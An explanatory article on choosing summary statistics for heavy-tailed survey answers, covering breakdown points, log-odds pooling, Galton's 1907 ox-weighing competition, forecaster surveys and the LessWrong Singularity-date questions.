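# Summarising extreme and heavy-tailed answers in surveys of probabilities and dates

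## How one number can stand for many estimates

Researchers sometimes survey people for a number that nobody can look up, such as the probability that an event will happen or the number of years until it does. They ask households about inflation, economists about climate damage, and AI specialists about when machines will be able to do human work. Most readers see only a summary, which is one number that the analyst has computed from all the answers.

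For many kinds of data, such as the heights of a thousand adults, the choice of summary hardly changes the result. It matters more for guesses about distant dates and rare events, because people's answers can differ by factors of a thousand or a million. People also favour round numbers, so answers pile up at values such as 0, 5, 10, 50 and 100 (statisticians call this heaping), and some respondents answer exactly 0 or 100 percent. Two analysts can therefore publish results from the same answers that differ more than tenfold, even if neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

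### Nine answers and six summaries

Suppose nine people answer the question "How many years until X?" and their answers, in order, are 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 50, 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000.

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. Here the sum is 1,001,225 and the mean is about 111,247 years, which is far from any of the nine answers. The largest answer makes up 99.9 percent of the sum, so the mean is roughly that answer divided by nine. A set of answers has a heavy tail when a few of them are large enough to dominate the mean.

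The median is the middle answer when all are in order, here the fifth, 30 years. (With an even number of answers, it is usually the point halfway between the middle two.) The quartiles are the three values that cut the ordered answers into four equal parts, and the median is the second of them. The interquartile range runs from the first to the third. If we take the third and seventh answers as the lower and upper quartiles, the range is 10 to 100 years. Another common convention puts the upper quartile halfway between the seventh and eighth answers, at 550 years. With thousands of respondents the two conventions nearly always agree, but in a small group with a heavy tail they can give very different values.

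A trimmed mean is the mean after the analyst drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers. Dropping one from each end leaves seven answers with a mean of about 174. That is still high compared with the median of 30 because the remaining answers include 1,000, which makes up most of their total. Dropping two from each end gives a mean of 42.

A winsorized mean counts all nine people but moves the most extreme answers to a less extreme limit. In the standard version, which *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002) describes, the limit is the nearest remaining answer. The 5 becomes a 10, the 1,000,000 becomes a second 1,000, and the mean of the nine is about 248. The American statistician John Tukey named the procedure after a colleague, Charlie Winsor. Tukey wanted to reduce the influence of extreme values without discarding them, though Huber points out that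 trimming was later found to do this already. A trimmed answer still has some effect because it helps determine which other answers are trimmed. Analysts can also fix the limit in advance, for example by counting every answer above 500 as 500, which gives a mean of about 136.

Finally, the geometric mean multiplies the n answers together and takes the nth root, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting back. (The ordinary mean is called the arithmetic mean when the two need to be distinguished.) For the nine answers, the geometric mean is about 105. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100,000 to 1,000,000, so the largest answer is still far from the others, but much less so than on an ordinary scale.

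The table also shows each summary recalculated after the ninth person changes their answer from a million years to a billion, and the number of answers someone would have to corrupt to make that summary as large as they liked.

| Summary | Result (years) | Result if the million were a billion | Corrupted answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 111,247 | 111,111,247 | 1 of 9 |
| Geometric mean | 105 | 225 | 1 of 9 |
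| Winsorized mean, one replaced at each end | 248 | 248 | 2 of 9 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 174 | 174 | 2 of 9 |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped at each end | 42 | 42 | 3 of 9 |
| Median | 30 | 30 | 5 of 9 |

### The breakdown point

The last column of the table, written as a share, is the breakdown point, which is the share of answers that must be corrupted before a summary can be pushed to any value. For the mean it is one answer in n, which is practically zero in a large survey. For a trimmed mean it is roughly α, the share trimmed from each end. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* gives the exact figure as (⌊αn⌋ + 1)/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the analyst drops fewer answers from either end than the number of corrupted ones, a suitable corruption can still drive the result to infinity, according to *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed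 mean* (2025). A winsorized mean breaks at the same point as the trimmed mean, because when more answers are corrupted at one end than are moved, the limit they are moved to can itself be a corrupted answer.

The median has a breakdown point of about one half. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, defines the breakdown point as the largest share of bad answers that a summary can tolerate, whereas the table uses the smallest share that ruins it. Under the notes' definition, the mean scores 0 and the median of nine answers scores 4/9. The notes also prove that the jth smallest of n answers tolerates j − 1 or n − j bad answers, whichever is smaller. The third and seventh of nine therefore tolerate two each, so quartiles are sturdy but less so than the median, which tolerates four.

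No sensible summary has a breakdown point above one half. If someone shifts half of the answers by a thousand years, nothing in the numbers shows which half is genuine. The word "sensible" is needed because, as *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes, a constant has a breakdown point of 1. Corrupted data can't affect an analyst who always reports "30 years", but only because that analyst ignores all the answers.

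It is easy to make too much of the breakdown point. The geometric mean has the same breakdown point as the arithmetic mean, yet multiplying the largest answer by a thousand only about doubled it. (A single answer of 0 years, however, makes the geometric mean 0.) The median can also move a long way without "breaking". Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, call the traditional measure "very pessimistic" because it concerns only the worst case, and they propose asking instead how many answers must change to move a summary by a set amount. In the nine-answer example, replacing one low answer with a huge one moves the median from 30 to 50. Replacing two moves it to 100, and replacing three moves it to 1,000. Three people out of nine can therefore multiply the median by more than thirty, although it would take five to break it. The median would be much steadier with several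 hundred respondents clustered around the middle, but it deserves less trust than its reputation suggests when answers near the middle are sparse.

Huber, a founder of this branch of statistics, thought that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50 percent was "just as foolish" as uncritically using a procedure whose breakdown point is below 5 percent. He reports that Tukey advised routinely computing both the classical and the resistant summary, and thinking hard when they differ enough to matter. A mean of 111,247 and a median of 30 surely differ enough to matter.

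### Squared error and absolute error

The mean and the median solve different problems, so the mean is not a faulty median, though it may have looked like one so far.

Suppose one number, c, has to stand in for all nine answers, and each answer carries a penalty for its distance from c. If the penalty is the square of the distance, the total penalty is smallest at the mean, where the distances to the answers above c and below c add up to the same amount. If the penalty is the distance itself, the total is smallest at the median, where equally many answers lie on each side. This is because moving c up by one year adds a year of distance for every answer below it and removes a year for every answer above it, so the total falls as long as more answers lie above c than below. For the nine answers, the total distance is about 1.0 million years from the median and 1.8 million from the mean.

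The mean suits questions about totals. If the nine numbers were bills that one person had to pay, the total due would be nine times the mean, and a median of 30 would be very misleading. If instead each of the nine answers had an equal chance of being right, and every year of waiting did the same harm, the expected harm would depend on the mean. The median is better for questions about order, such as the date by which half of the respondents expect X to have happened.

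Good forecasters can look bad if they give means but are scored by a measure that favours medians. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset price and had three imaginary forecasters predict it 100,000 times. A statistician who knew how the simulation worked always gave the true mean for the next day, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. This happened because the median minimises expected absolute error, and the prices had a long upper tail that made their median less than half their mean. A forecaster who gave the median had an average absolute error of 0.86.

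The same thing happens with forecasts of how long something will take. In the simulations in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026), scoring forecasts of the mean by absolute error ranked forecasters incorrectly, and asking for medians instead corrected the ranking.

### Probabilities, odds and log odds

Probabilities lie between 0 and 100 percent, so one extreme answer among nine can shift the arithmetic mean by at most about 11 percentage points. For a rare event, though, that is an enormous shift. If eight people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01 percent and a ninth says 10 percent, the arithmetic mean is 1.12 percent, more than a hundred times the median. The answers still have a heavy tail, which is visible in their ratios rather than their differences.

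Odds are a way of doing so. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9 and 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99. The logarithm of the odds, or log odds, stretches the scale near its two ends. Going from 50 to 49 percent changes the log odds by 0.04, whereas going from 1.1 to 0.1 percent changes them by 2.4, although both are moves of one percentage point. The geometric mean of odds is the probability p* that results from averaging the log odds of n answers and converting back:

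log(p*/(1 − p*)) = (1/n) × [log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + log(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))]

For the eight people at 0.01 percent and the one at 10 percent, p* is about 0.02 percent. The methods differ less in the middle of the scale. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) imagines three weather models that put the chance of a hurricane striking Miami at 10, 25 and 70 percent. The arithmetic mean of these forecasts is 35 percent, the geometric mean of odds gives about 31 percent, and the median is 25 percent.

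The argument for working in log odds is that they measure evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new information, each piece of evidence adds an amount to a person's log odds. Averaging log odds therefore gives the view of an imaginary person whose evidence is of average strength. Neyman gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and neither saw a monster. Each gives 0.04 percent to the bed they checked and 49.98 percent to each of the others. Averaging the probabilities leaves the third bed at 49.98 percent, which loses most of what the two experts know between them. The geometric method, extended to three outcomes, gives the third bed about 94.6 percent.

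The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean of probabilities instead. In its example, two experts give an event probabilities of 1 percent and 10 percent, and we have no idea which expert to trust. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2 percent. But if exactly one expert has the right probability, and each is equally likely to be that one, the chance of the event is the arithmetic mean, 5.5 percent. The geometric method makes better use of a low answer that reflects real knowledge the other expert lacks, but averaging the probabilities is safer if the low answer may simply be wrong. An analyst working from anonymous survey forms often can't tell which is the case.

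The geometric mean of odds also fails when someone answers exactly 0 or 100 percent. A probability of 0 has odds of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the average of the logarithms is minus infinity too. A single answer of 0 among ten thousand therefore makes the summary 0, and a single answer of 100 percent makes it 100 percent. If the survey contains both, the result is undefined. For this reason, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, restrict the method to people who give every possibility a probability above zero.

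Survey respondents don't follow this restriction, so an analyst using the method has to replace each 0 with a small number that the respondent didn't choose, and that number can greatly affect the summary. If eight people say 10 percent and one says 0, replacing the 0 with 1 percent gives a summary of 7.8 percent. Replacing it with 1 in 10,000 gives 4.9 percent, and replacing it with 1 in a million gives 3.0 percent. The median is 10 percent in every case.

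### Where extreme answers come from

How to treat an answer of a million years depends on why the respondent gave it. They may have typed extra zeros by mistake, or been joking. They may have misread the question. For example, a respondent who thinks it asks for a calendar year might write 2050, which is then recorded as 2,050 years. Or they may believe that X is almost impossible and have chosen a huge number to express that.

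The analyst can delete a typing error or a joke without losing any information about X. A misread question sometimes still yields a usable answer. If a respondent wrote 2050 when asked for a number of years, the analyst can subtract the year of the survey. Sincere beliefs, however extreme, are what the survey was meant to collect, so deleting them misreports what people think. If the sincere extremes are mostly late dates, deleting them also biases the result towards earlier ones.

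A sincere answer of a million years looks the same in the spreadsheet as a mistaken one. Other answers from the same person can help distinguish them. Someone who says a million years and also gives X a 0.001 percent chance this century probably means it, while someone who gives X a 60 percent chance within fifty years has made a mistake somewhere. When there are no other answers to check against, analysts often use an outlier rule, a stated test for which answers to remove before summarising. An analyst who chooses the rule after seeing the results can largely determine the summary. Removing the million from the nine answers lowers the mean to 153, and removing the thousand as well lowers it to 32. Even the median falls, from 30 to 25 and then to 20.

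Trimming does not avoid the problem either. Steinhardt (2023), in *Lecture 8* of a university forecasting course, describes trimming as giving zero weight to distant answers, on the implicit reasoning that they "are probably wrong". They sometimes are, but if 95 percent of a class say 99 percent and the rest say 50, the mean is 96.55 percent and Steinhardt's 5 percent trimmed mean is 99, which excludes the dissenters entirely. Whether this is acceptable depends on the purpose of the summary. Dietrich and List distinguish between a collective opinion that represents the individuals fairly and one that tracks the truth. Fair representation may require equal weight for everyone, while someone seeking the truth can reasonably give less weight to people who know less. Readers cannot judge whether dropping the dissenters was right if a survey report does not state which of the two aims it has.

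### Disagreement between people and doubt within each person

The interquartile range of 10 to 100 years describes how far the nine people disagree, but not how sure any of them is. The person who answered 30 might be confident to within five years, or might have almost left the box blank.

A single number from an uncertain person is also ambiguous. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who note that forecasters asked for a "best prediction" may report the mean, median or most likely value of their own probability distribution. These numbers are very different when the distribution has heavy tails. Someone who thinks X has an even chance of happening within 30 years, but a 1 percent chance of taking a million years, could honestly report either a median of 30 years or a mean above 10,000 years.

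Some surveys therefore ask each person for a cumulative distribution, a curve giving the probability that the event has happened by each year. Averaging the curves year by year produces a combined distribution that contains both kinds of spread. Its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means, a rule Steinhardt gives for separating the two. If one person expects X in 20 years, another expects it in 60, and each has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 years, the combined variance is 100 + 400 = 500, a standard deviation of about 22 years. The 100 comes from each person's own uncertainty and the 400 from the disagreement between them. A survey that collects one number per person can estimate only the disagreement, so nine people who all wrote "30" would show no spread,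 even if they were all guessing.

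## The ox-weighing competition of 1907 and the argument for the median

The best-known argument for the median comes from the English statistician Francis Galton, who tried the median out on guesses of an ox's weight. At the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth, visitors could pay sixpence for a numbered card and write down what they thought the ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The best guesses won prizes. Galton later borrowed the cards, discarded thirteen that were defective or illegible, and put the remaining 787 in order.

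The guesses included unusually few extreme values. The competitors could see the ox, and some of them judged cattle for a living. Galton (1907) wrote in *Vox Populi* that the entry fee had also deterred practical jokers. Half of the guesses lay between 1,162 and 1,236 lb, and nine in ten lay between 1,074 and 1,293 lb. Galton gave the median as 1,207 lb and the true weight as 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8 percent. He thought this result reflected better on democratic judgment than people might have expected.

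### The corrected figures

Galton's published median, weight and error are all slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, traced the mistakes through Galton's working papers. The organiser's letter gives the weight as 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 pounds, which is 1,197 lb. The middle guess, the 394th of 787, is 1,208 lb. Galton's handwritten draft has the right median and the right error (11 lb) but gives the weight as 1,198 lb, so the subtraction doesn't work. Someone seems to have noticed this and changed the median to 1,207 lb instead of changing the weight to 1,197 lb.

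| | As published in 1907 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed weight | 1,198 lb | 1,197 lb |
| Median guess | 1,207 lb | 1,208 lb |
| Error of the median | 9 lb | 11 lb |
| Mean guess | 1,197 lb | 1,197 lb |
| Error of the mean | 1 lb | 0 |

Galton gave the mean only in a letter published three weeks after the article. It exactly equals the corrected weight. Wallis's figures should be preferred because they come from the organiser's letter and the ranked list of guesses, but the old ones are still used. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives 1,198 and 1,207.

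### "One Vote, One Value"

Galton had made the case for the median a week before the ox article, in a letter to *Nature* headed "One Vote, One Value". The letter was about juries assessing damages and committees deciding how much money to grant. Each member has a sum in mind, and Galton thought each should have equal authority. He objected that the mean "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", a complaint his biographer Karl Pearson quotes in *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*.

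Suppose five jurors propose £100, £120, £150, £180 and £2,000. The mean is £510, which four of the five consider too much. If the fifth juror writes £4,000 instead, the mean rises to £910, so that juror gains influence by being more extreme. The median is £150 either way. It is also the only figure that a majority would not vote down, because at least three jurors would consider any larger sum too high and at least three would consider any smaller sum too low.

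Voting theorists call an option that wins or ties every head-to-head vote a Condorcet winner. *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making* (2016) gives this property and resistance to outliers as Galton's two reasons for preferring the median. The argument assumes only that each person prefers sums nearer to their own. Then, in a vote between the median and a higher sum, everyone whose own sum is at or below the median votes for the median.

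Dietrich and List point out that the median also has the advantage of requiring only that the answers can be ranked, whereas a mean depends on the scale. If experts could equally well measure an earthquake's severity on a linear or a logarithmic scale, averaging their estimates would give different answers on the two scales, but the same expert would give the median estimate on both.

They also show a limit of the majority argument, which is that a majority can back each of three figures that can't all be true. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP, and each expert's three numbers are consistent. The median output per worker (€106,000) times the median number of workers (26 million) is €2,756 billion, but the median GDP estimate is €2,900 billion. Means are also inconsistent here, since multiplying the first two gives €3,090 billion,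 while the mean GDP estimate is about €3,016 billion.

### Hooker's reply and Galton's answer

Two weeks after the ox article, *Nature* printed a letter from a reader named Hooker, who wished that Galton had also reported the mean. Working without the cards, he estimated it from Galton's published table at about 1,196 lb and observed that this was much closer to the weight of the ox than the median was. The Wellcome Collection's archive record *Lodge, Sir Oliver Joseph* lists letters in which the physicist Oliver Lodge also asked Galton for the average of all the votes, with a mathematics lecturer's calculations attached.

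Galton (1907) replied in *Ballot Box* that Hooker had missed the point. He had wanted to show which figure a ballot would have to produce, and did not intend to discuss the "much-discussed" question of whether means or medians are better in general. But he added that removing any one answer shifts the median by only half a place in the order, while it may change the mean of a small group a great deal. He also gave the exact mean, 1,197 lb, and praised Hooker's short cut for coming so close to it. He did not comment on the mean having been more accurate than the median.

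Galton had not changed his mind by 1908. A passage from his memoirs of that year, reproduced in Overcoming Bias' *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?*, repeats the advice to juries and the objection to averaging, and gives the median guess for the ox but not the mean of 1,197 lb. The blog post also describes a later dispute over the story. James Surowiecki's popular book *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) opens with the ox and uses the mean as the crowd's guess. David Levy and Sandra Peart accused Surowiecki of getting Galton wrong, then found that Galton had published the mean, and apologised. They were still right that Galton never defended the mean as the crowd's guess.

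### A majority against the right answer

Galton's argument works well for juries, because there is no true amount of damages and a verdict that most jurors reject is hard to defend. But an ox has a true weight, and a majority preference is not evidence of what it is.

According to Wallis, exactly one competitor at Plymouth guessed the correct weight of 1,197 lb, and that guess ranked 353rd from the lowest. The other 434 of the 787 competitors, or 55 percent, guessed higher, so in a vote the majority would have rejected the correct weight as too low.

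The cranks' guesses also made the mean more accurate. Low guesses were spread further from the middle than high ones. The lowest twentieth were at least 133 lb below the published median, while the highest twentieth were at least 86 lb above it. The low guesses pulled the mean down to the true weight, 11 lb below the median. Wallis notes that trimming equal shares from both ends moves the estimate back towards the median and makes it worse. Pearson, in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, found that even the midpoint of the two quartiles, 1,199 lb, was more accurate than the median.

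The mean's accuracy here doesn't make it the better summary of guesses in general. If a fresh crowd of the same kind had guessed, the mean would typically have moved by about 2 lb and the median by about 3 lb. The first figure follows from Pearson's standard deviation of 61.9 lb, and the second, which is rougher, from the spacing of the guesses near the middle of Galton's table. The 11 lb gap between the mean and the median is therefore too large to be explained by which visitors happened to buy a card. It comes from the lopsided spread of the guesses, which won't always pull the mean towards the true weight. Had the ox weighed 1,208 lb, the median of the same guesses would have been more accurate than the mean.

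The choice between the mean and the median may hardly matter for ordinary physical quantities. In *Human biases in body measurement estimation*, Martynov et al. (2020) collected guesses of people's height and weight from photographs, with 45 guesses per photograph, and found only a marginal difference in accuracy between the two.

### How much information the median wastes

A purely statistical objection to the median is that it can vary more from sample to sample than the mean. Suppose the guesses follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on the true value, with standard deviation σ. The variance of the mean of n guesses is then σ²/n, and the variance of their median is approximately πσ²/(2n). Dividing the first by the second gives the median's efficiency relative to the mean, which is 2/π, or about 64 percent. On these assumptions, the median of Galton's 787 guesses is only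 about as precise as the mean of 501.

The loss is a little smaller in small groups. Course notes from Binghamton University's *Asymptotics of estimators* report a simulation of 10,000 samples of 20, in which the ratio was 69 percent.

The median loses information because it depends only on whether each guess is above or below a point, while the mean also depends on how far away it is. Those distances improve the estimate when errors are normal, but when the tails are heavy, the distances of the most extreme answers are mostly noise. The variance of the mean is still σ²/n, while the variance of the median is roughly 1/(4nf²), where f is the density of answers at the median (how tightly they cluster there). The median is therefore more efficient whenever 4f²σ² is greater than 1. A few wild answers can push this value up because they can make σ² enormous while barely changing f.

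Very little contamination is enough to make the median more efficient than the mean. If 99 percent of answers come from one normal distribution and 1 percent come from another with the same centre but ten times the standard deviation, the median is about 24 percent more efficient.

*Example of efficiency for mean vs. median* compares the two using Student's t, a family of symmetric distributions whose tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease. The mean is more efficient above 4.68 degrees of freedom and the median below. At 3, the median is about 1.6 times as efficient as the mean. At 1, the mean does not converge on a value, however many answers the analyst collects.

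Galton's guesses were near the boundary. Wallis fitted a lopsided version of Student's t to them and got 4.97 degrees of freedom for the lower part and 2.73 for the upper. Answers such as "a million years" are far past the boundary, but efficiency is only part of the comparison for them. Answers about dates usually have a long tail on one side only, so the mean and the median would differ even with unlimited respondents, and the analyst has to decide which one to estimate.

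### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

One competition can't settle which summary is more accurate, and the entrants may not have been an ordinary crowd. In a letter to *Nature*, F. H. Perry-Coste objected that most people who entered such competitions were butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle, so Galton had measured the judgment of experts rather than the general public. Galton disagreed but admitted that he had no facts to check this against.

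Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, tested a crowd that was certainly expert, the economists who predict indicators such as GDP, unemployment and inflation in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. Each survey covers the current quarter and the next four. They treated each combination of indicator, survey date and forecast distance as a separate contest, which gave 15,455 contests with an average of 35 participants.

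| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contests in which the crowd beat every participant | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Share in which it beat a majority of participants | 0.67 | always at least half of them |
| Average error, as a percentage of the true value | 20 | 19 |

The median looks better in every row, but the first two rows are less informative than they seem. The median would be closer to the true value than half of the participants' answers even if those answers were random numbers. If the true value lies above the median, every answer below the median is further away, and the reverse holds if it lies below.

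Siqueira Neto and Fontanari define the median so that it is always one participant's own forecast, which means it can't be more accurate than everyone's. Bet On It's *Surowiecki's Levy and Peart's Mistake* makes the same point about Galton's ox. The median's 0.026 for "beat every participant" is therefore the share of contests in which nobody did better than the middle forecaster. A forecaster drawn at random from 35 would come first in about one contest in 35, or 0.029 of the time, so the median was no likelier to win than anyone else. The mean can fall between forecasts and beat every one of them, so its 0.015 measures something different.

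In straightforward accuracy the two were almost tied, with the median closer to the truth in 50.4 percent of contests.

The mean also has an arithmetical guarantee that its error is never larger than the average error of the participants. This guarantee is of very little use when the answers have a heavy tail. If X happens after 40 years, the mean of the nine waiting times from 5 to 1,000,000 years is wrong by 111,207 years, and the participants' average error is 111,235 years. The guarantee holds, but eight of the nine people were closer than the mean. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020), an earlier study of the same survey, describes a similar result among professionals, in a contest where about 85 percent of individuals beat the mean.

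Siqueira Neto and Fontanari are sceptical about crowds in general. A participant picked at random had an average error of 22 percent. Combining everyone's forecasts reduced this by only two or three points, while the winners averaged 15 percent. They think the crowd's reputation comes mostly from selective attention, because people retell the story of the ox and forget the failures. They cite three lesser-known experiments in which the mean guess was out by 16.5 percent for the number of candies in a jar, 1.8 percent for the length of a paper strip and 28.4 percent for the number of pages in a book.

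They also reject the popular explanation that individual errors cancel out, on the grounds that lopsided sets of forecasts were no less accurate than symmetrical ones. That seems to me weak evidence against cancellation, since a symmetrical set of forecasts can still be centred on the wrong number.

The case for selective attention is stronger, but it also depends on how the errors are summarised. The crowd was within 5 percent of the truth in 58 percent of contests, so its median error was below 5 percent. Its average error was 20 percent because a minority of contests had very large errors, including about 3 percent in which the error exceeded the true value.

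## Open-ended date questions in the LessWrong surveys

When survey respondents can enter any year, their answers sometimes differ by a factor of a thousand. The reader surveys of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning whose members take a strong interest in AI, are a well-documented case. Volunteers have run these surveys in most years since 2009. They have repeatedly asked readers to estimate the date of the Singularity, a loosely defined moment when machines smarter than people begin to change the world too fast for anyone to predict.

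### The 2011 question

The blogger Scott Alexander ran the 2011 survey, which 1,090 people took. He asked them for the year that the Singularity was equally likely to fall before or after, and told them to leave the box blank if they thought it would never happen. Alexander called the mean of the answers useless because some people had entered very high numbers, so he reported the quartiles instead, which were 2050, 2080 and 2150.

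The 2009 results included a mean, the year 9899, and a median of 2067. Alexander attributed the gap to one person who had insisted on the year 100,000, but there were probably other huge answers too. The survey had 166 respondents, and if they all answered the question, a single answer of 100,000 would have raised the mean by only about 600 years. That answer alone could have produced a mean of 9899 only if about a dozen people had answered.

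The 2011 survey also asked the same respondents when Isaac Newton published the *Principia Mathematica*, and the mean worked well for this past date. The guesses ranged from 1250 to 1960, with a mean of 1687, the correct year, and a median of 1680. Anyone who knows roughly who Newton was can be wrong by a few centuries at most, in either direction, whereas a guess about the Singularity can be only a few decades too early but any number of years too late.

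Alexander also worried that an earlier question mentioning the year 2100 might have anchored people's answers, pulling them towards that number. After the first 104 responses, Alexander changed the order of the questions, and a t-test found no significant difference between the answers before and after the change. But a t-test judges the difference between two means against the spread of the answers, so if the huge answers were still in the data, they would have hidden almost any effect on the ordinary ones. Comparing the two medians would have been a better check.

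### When "never" is nearly as likely as not

Some of the very high answers may have been sincere. Respondents disagreed about what the question meant, and under one reading a thoughtful person could give a year in the hundreds of thousands.

Under the conditional reading, respondents assume that the Singularity will happen and give the year they think it is equally likely to come before or after. Under the unconditional reading, "never" counts as "after", so they give the year by which they think the Singularity is 50 percent likely to have happened. Respondents disagreed about which reading was the literal one.

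The two readings give the same year for someone who is certain that the Singularity will happen, and they differ more as "never" becomes more likely. Let q be the probability that it ever happens, and let F(t) be the probability that it happens within t years if it happens at all. The unconditional answer is the t at which q × F(t) reaches one half, so F(t) must equal 0.5/q. If q is 52 percent, F(t) must reach 96 percent, so the respondent has to report a date far into the tail of their own distribution for when it would happen.

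Suppose, for example, that F(t) = t/(t + 50). This person thinks that the Singularity, if it ever comes, has an even chance of coming within 50 years and a two-thirds chance of coming within 100. The unconditional answer is then 25/(q − 0.5) years.

| Probability that it ever happens | Conditional answer (years) | Unconditional answer (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 50 | 83 |
| 60% | 50 | 250 |
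| 52% | 50 | 1,250 |
| 50.1% | 50 | 25,000 |
| 50.01% | 50 | 250,000 |
| 50% or less | 50 | none |

Everyone in this table agrees about the timing, and the people in the 52 and 50.01 percent rows also give nearly the same probability, yet their unconditional answers differ by a factor of 200. One respondent in 2011 remarked that a single person at about 50.01 percent who used the unconditional reading would be reason enough not to publish only a mean.

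Another respondent gave an example in which the yearly chance of a Singularity is 0.03 percent for the next thousand years and then halves every thousand years. The total chance that it ever happens is about 52 percent, and half of that falls within the first thousand years, so the conditional answer is about 3011. The respondent put the unconditional answer at around 7000, but an exact calculation gives about 6500.

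The instruction to leave the box blank did not help people in the last row. Someone who gives the Singularity a 45 percent chance has no unconditional date to give, but a blank would wrongly imply that they think it will never happen. Blanks also leave sceptics out of the summary. In 2014, 1,177 of the 1,503 respondents gave a year, and the quartiles were 2060, 2090 and 2150. If the other 326 all expected no Singularity and are counted as later than any date, the middle respondent is the 752nd, about 64 percent of the way up the list of dates, and the median moves from 2090 to somewhere between 2090 and 2150. This is an upper limit on the effect, because many of the 326 probably skipped the question. Counting "never" as later than any date works for a median but not for a mean, which needs a number for every answer.

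### Removing answers and repairing them

The 2012 survey made the condition explicit, and later ones kept it. In 2016 the question asked for a year with an even chance of the Singularity falling before or after it, "conditional on the Singularity occurring". The condition should have eliminated the sincere answers of 250,000 years, but it could not prevent jokes and mistakes. A reader of the raw 2012 data found the answers 2147483647, 30 and 1800. The first is the largest whole number that many computer programs can store, so it was surely a joke. The 30 may well have meant "in 30 years".

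| Survey | Mean of all answers | Mean after removals | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 9899 | not given | median 2067 |
| 2011 | not given | not given | 2050, 2080, 2150 |
| 2014 | not given | 2143 | 2060, 2090, 2150 |
| 2016 | 8.1 × 10¹⁶ | not given | median 2080 |
| 2022 | 9476 | 2059 | 2035, 2043, 2060 |
| 2023 | 2051 | 2071 or 2059 | 2033, 2040, 2060 |
| 2024 | 2677 | 2062 | 2032, 2040, 2060 |

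The enormous mean for 2016 comes from the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, which did not filter out what it called the silly answers. The published sum and standard deviation are both consistent with a single answer of 10²⁰ among the 1,233 given. The median was 2080, the same as in 2011.

In the 2022 survey, removing three of the 135 answers lowered the mean from 9476 to 2059 but moved the median by only half a year. *2022 Survey Results* reports that years in the past or with more than four digits were removed. The three answers must have added up to roughly 1,007,000, and the standard deviation suggests that one of them was about a million.

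In the same survey, the author corrected some extreme answers instead of deleting them. One question asked for the population of Canada in 1970, in millions, and the mean answer was 3.5 million million people. Some respondents had evidently typed the full number, so the author divided every answer over a million by a million. The mean fell to 32 million and the median from 24 million to 20.5 million, against a true figure of 21 million. All 155 people stayed in the data. A similar correction might have improved the Singularity data from 2023. The author removed six years that were in the past, but the published means imply that these averaged only about 700, so at least some were probably waiting times rather than calendar years. Adding the survey year would have converted those to usable dates.

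Some answers should clearly be deleted. In 2011, one respondent claimed to spend 40,579 minutes a day on LessWrong, more than the 1,440 in a day. The mean was 21 minutes without that answer and would have been at least 58 with it. In 2024, one guess that Tokyo had 25 billion interconnected railway stations raised the mean of 242 guesses to 103 million. Without it, the mean was 729, much closer to the correct 882 than the median of 200. In 2023, however, when the survey asked for the weight of the Mars rover Opportunity, the median of 300 kg was closer to the correct 185 kg than the mean of 1,070 kg. As with Galton's ox, whether the skew helped the mean depended on whether the typical guess was too high or too low.

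### Outlier rules on the nine answers

An analyst who doesn't want to judge answers one by one can use a standard outlier test. For the nine waiting times used earlier (5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 50, 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000 years), the result depends heavily on which test the analyst chooses.

The most familiar rule removes any answer more than three standard deviations from the mean. Among nine answers it can never remove anything. Suppose eight answers are identical and the ninth is larger by d. The ninth answer raises the mean by d/9, so it lies 8d/9 above the mean, and the standard deviation comes to d/3. Its score, the distance from the mean in standard deviations, is therefore 8/3, or about 2.67, whether d is ten years or ten billion. Any variation among the other eight only lowers the score. For n answers the largest possible score is (n − 1)/√n, which first exceeds 3 when n is 11. (Dividing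 by n instead of n − 1 when calculating the standard deviation raises the limit for nine answers to 2.83, which is still too low.)

With a thousand answers, the rule can remove the largest one, but that answer may raise the cutoff so much that other extreme answers stay in. Statisticians call this masking. In the 2016 survey, the rule would have removed the answer of 10²⁰ but kept anything up to about 8.6 × 10¹⁸, and the remaining 1,232 answers would still have had a mean of about 4.8 million. The usual response is to apply the rule repeatedly, but the analyst must then decide when to stop.

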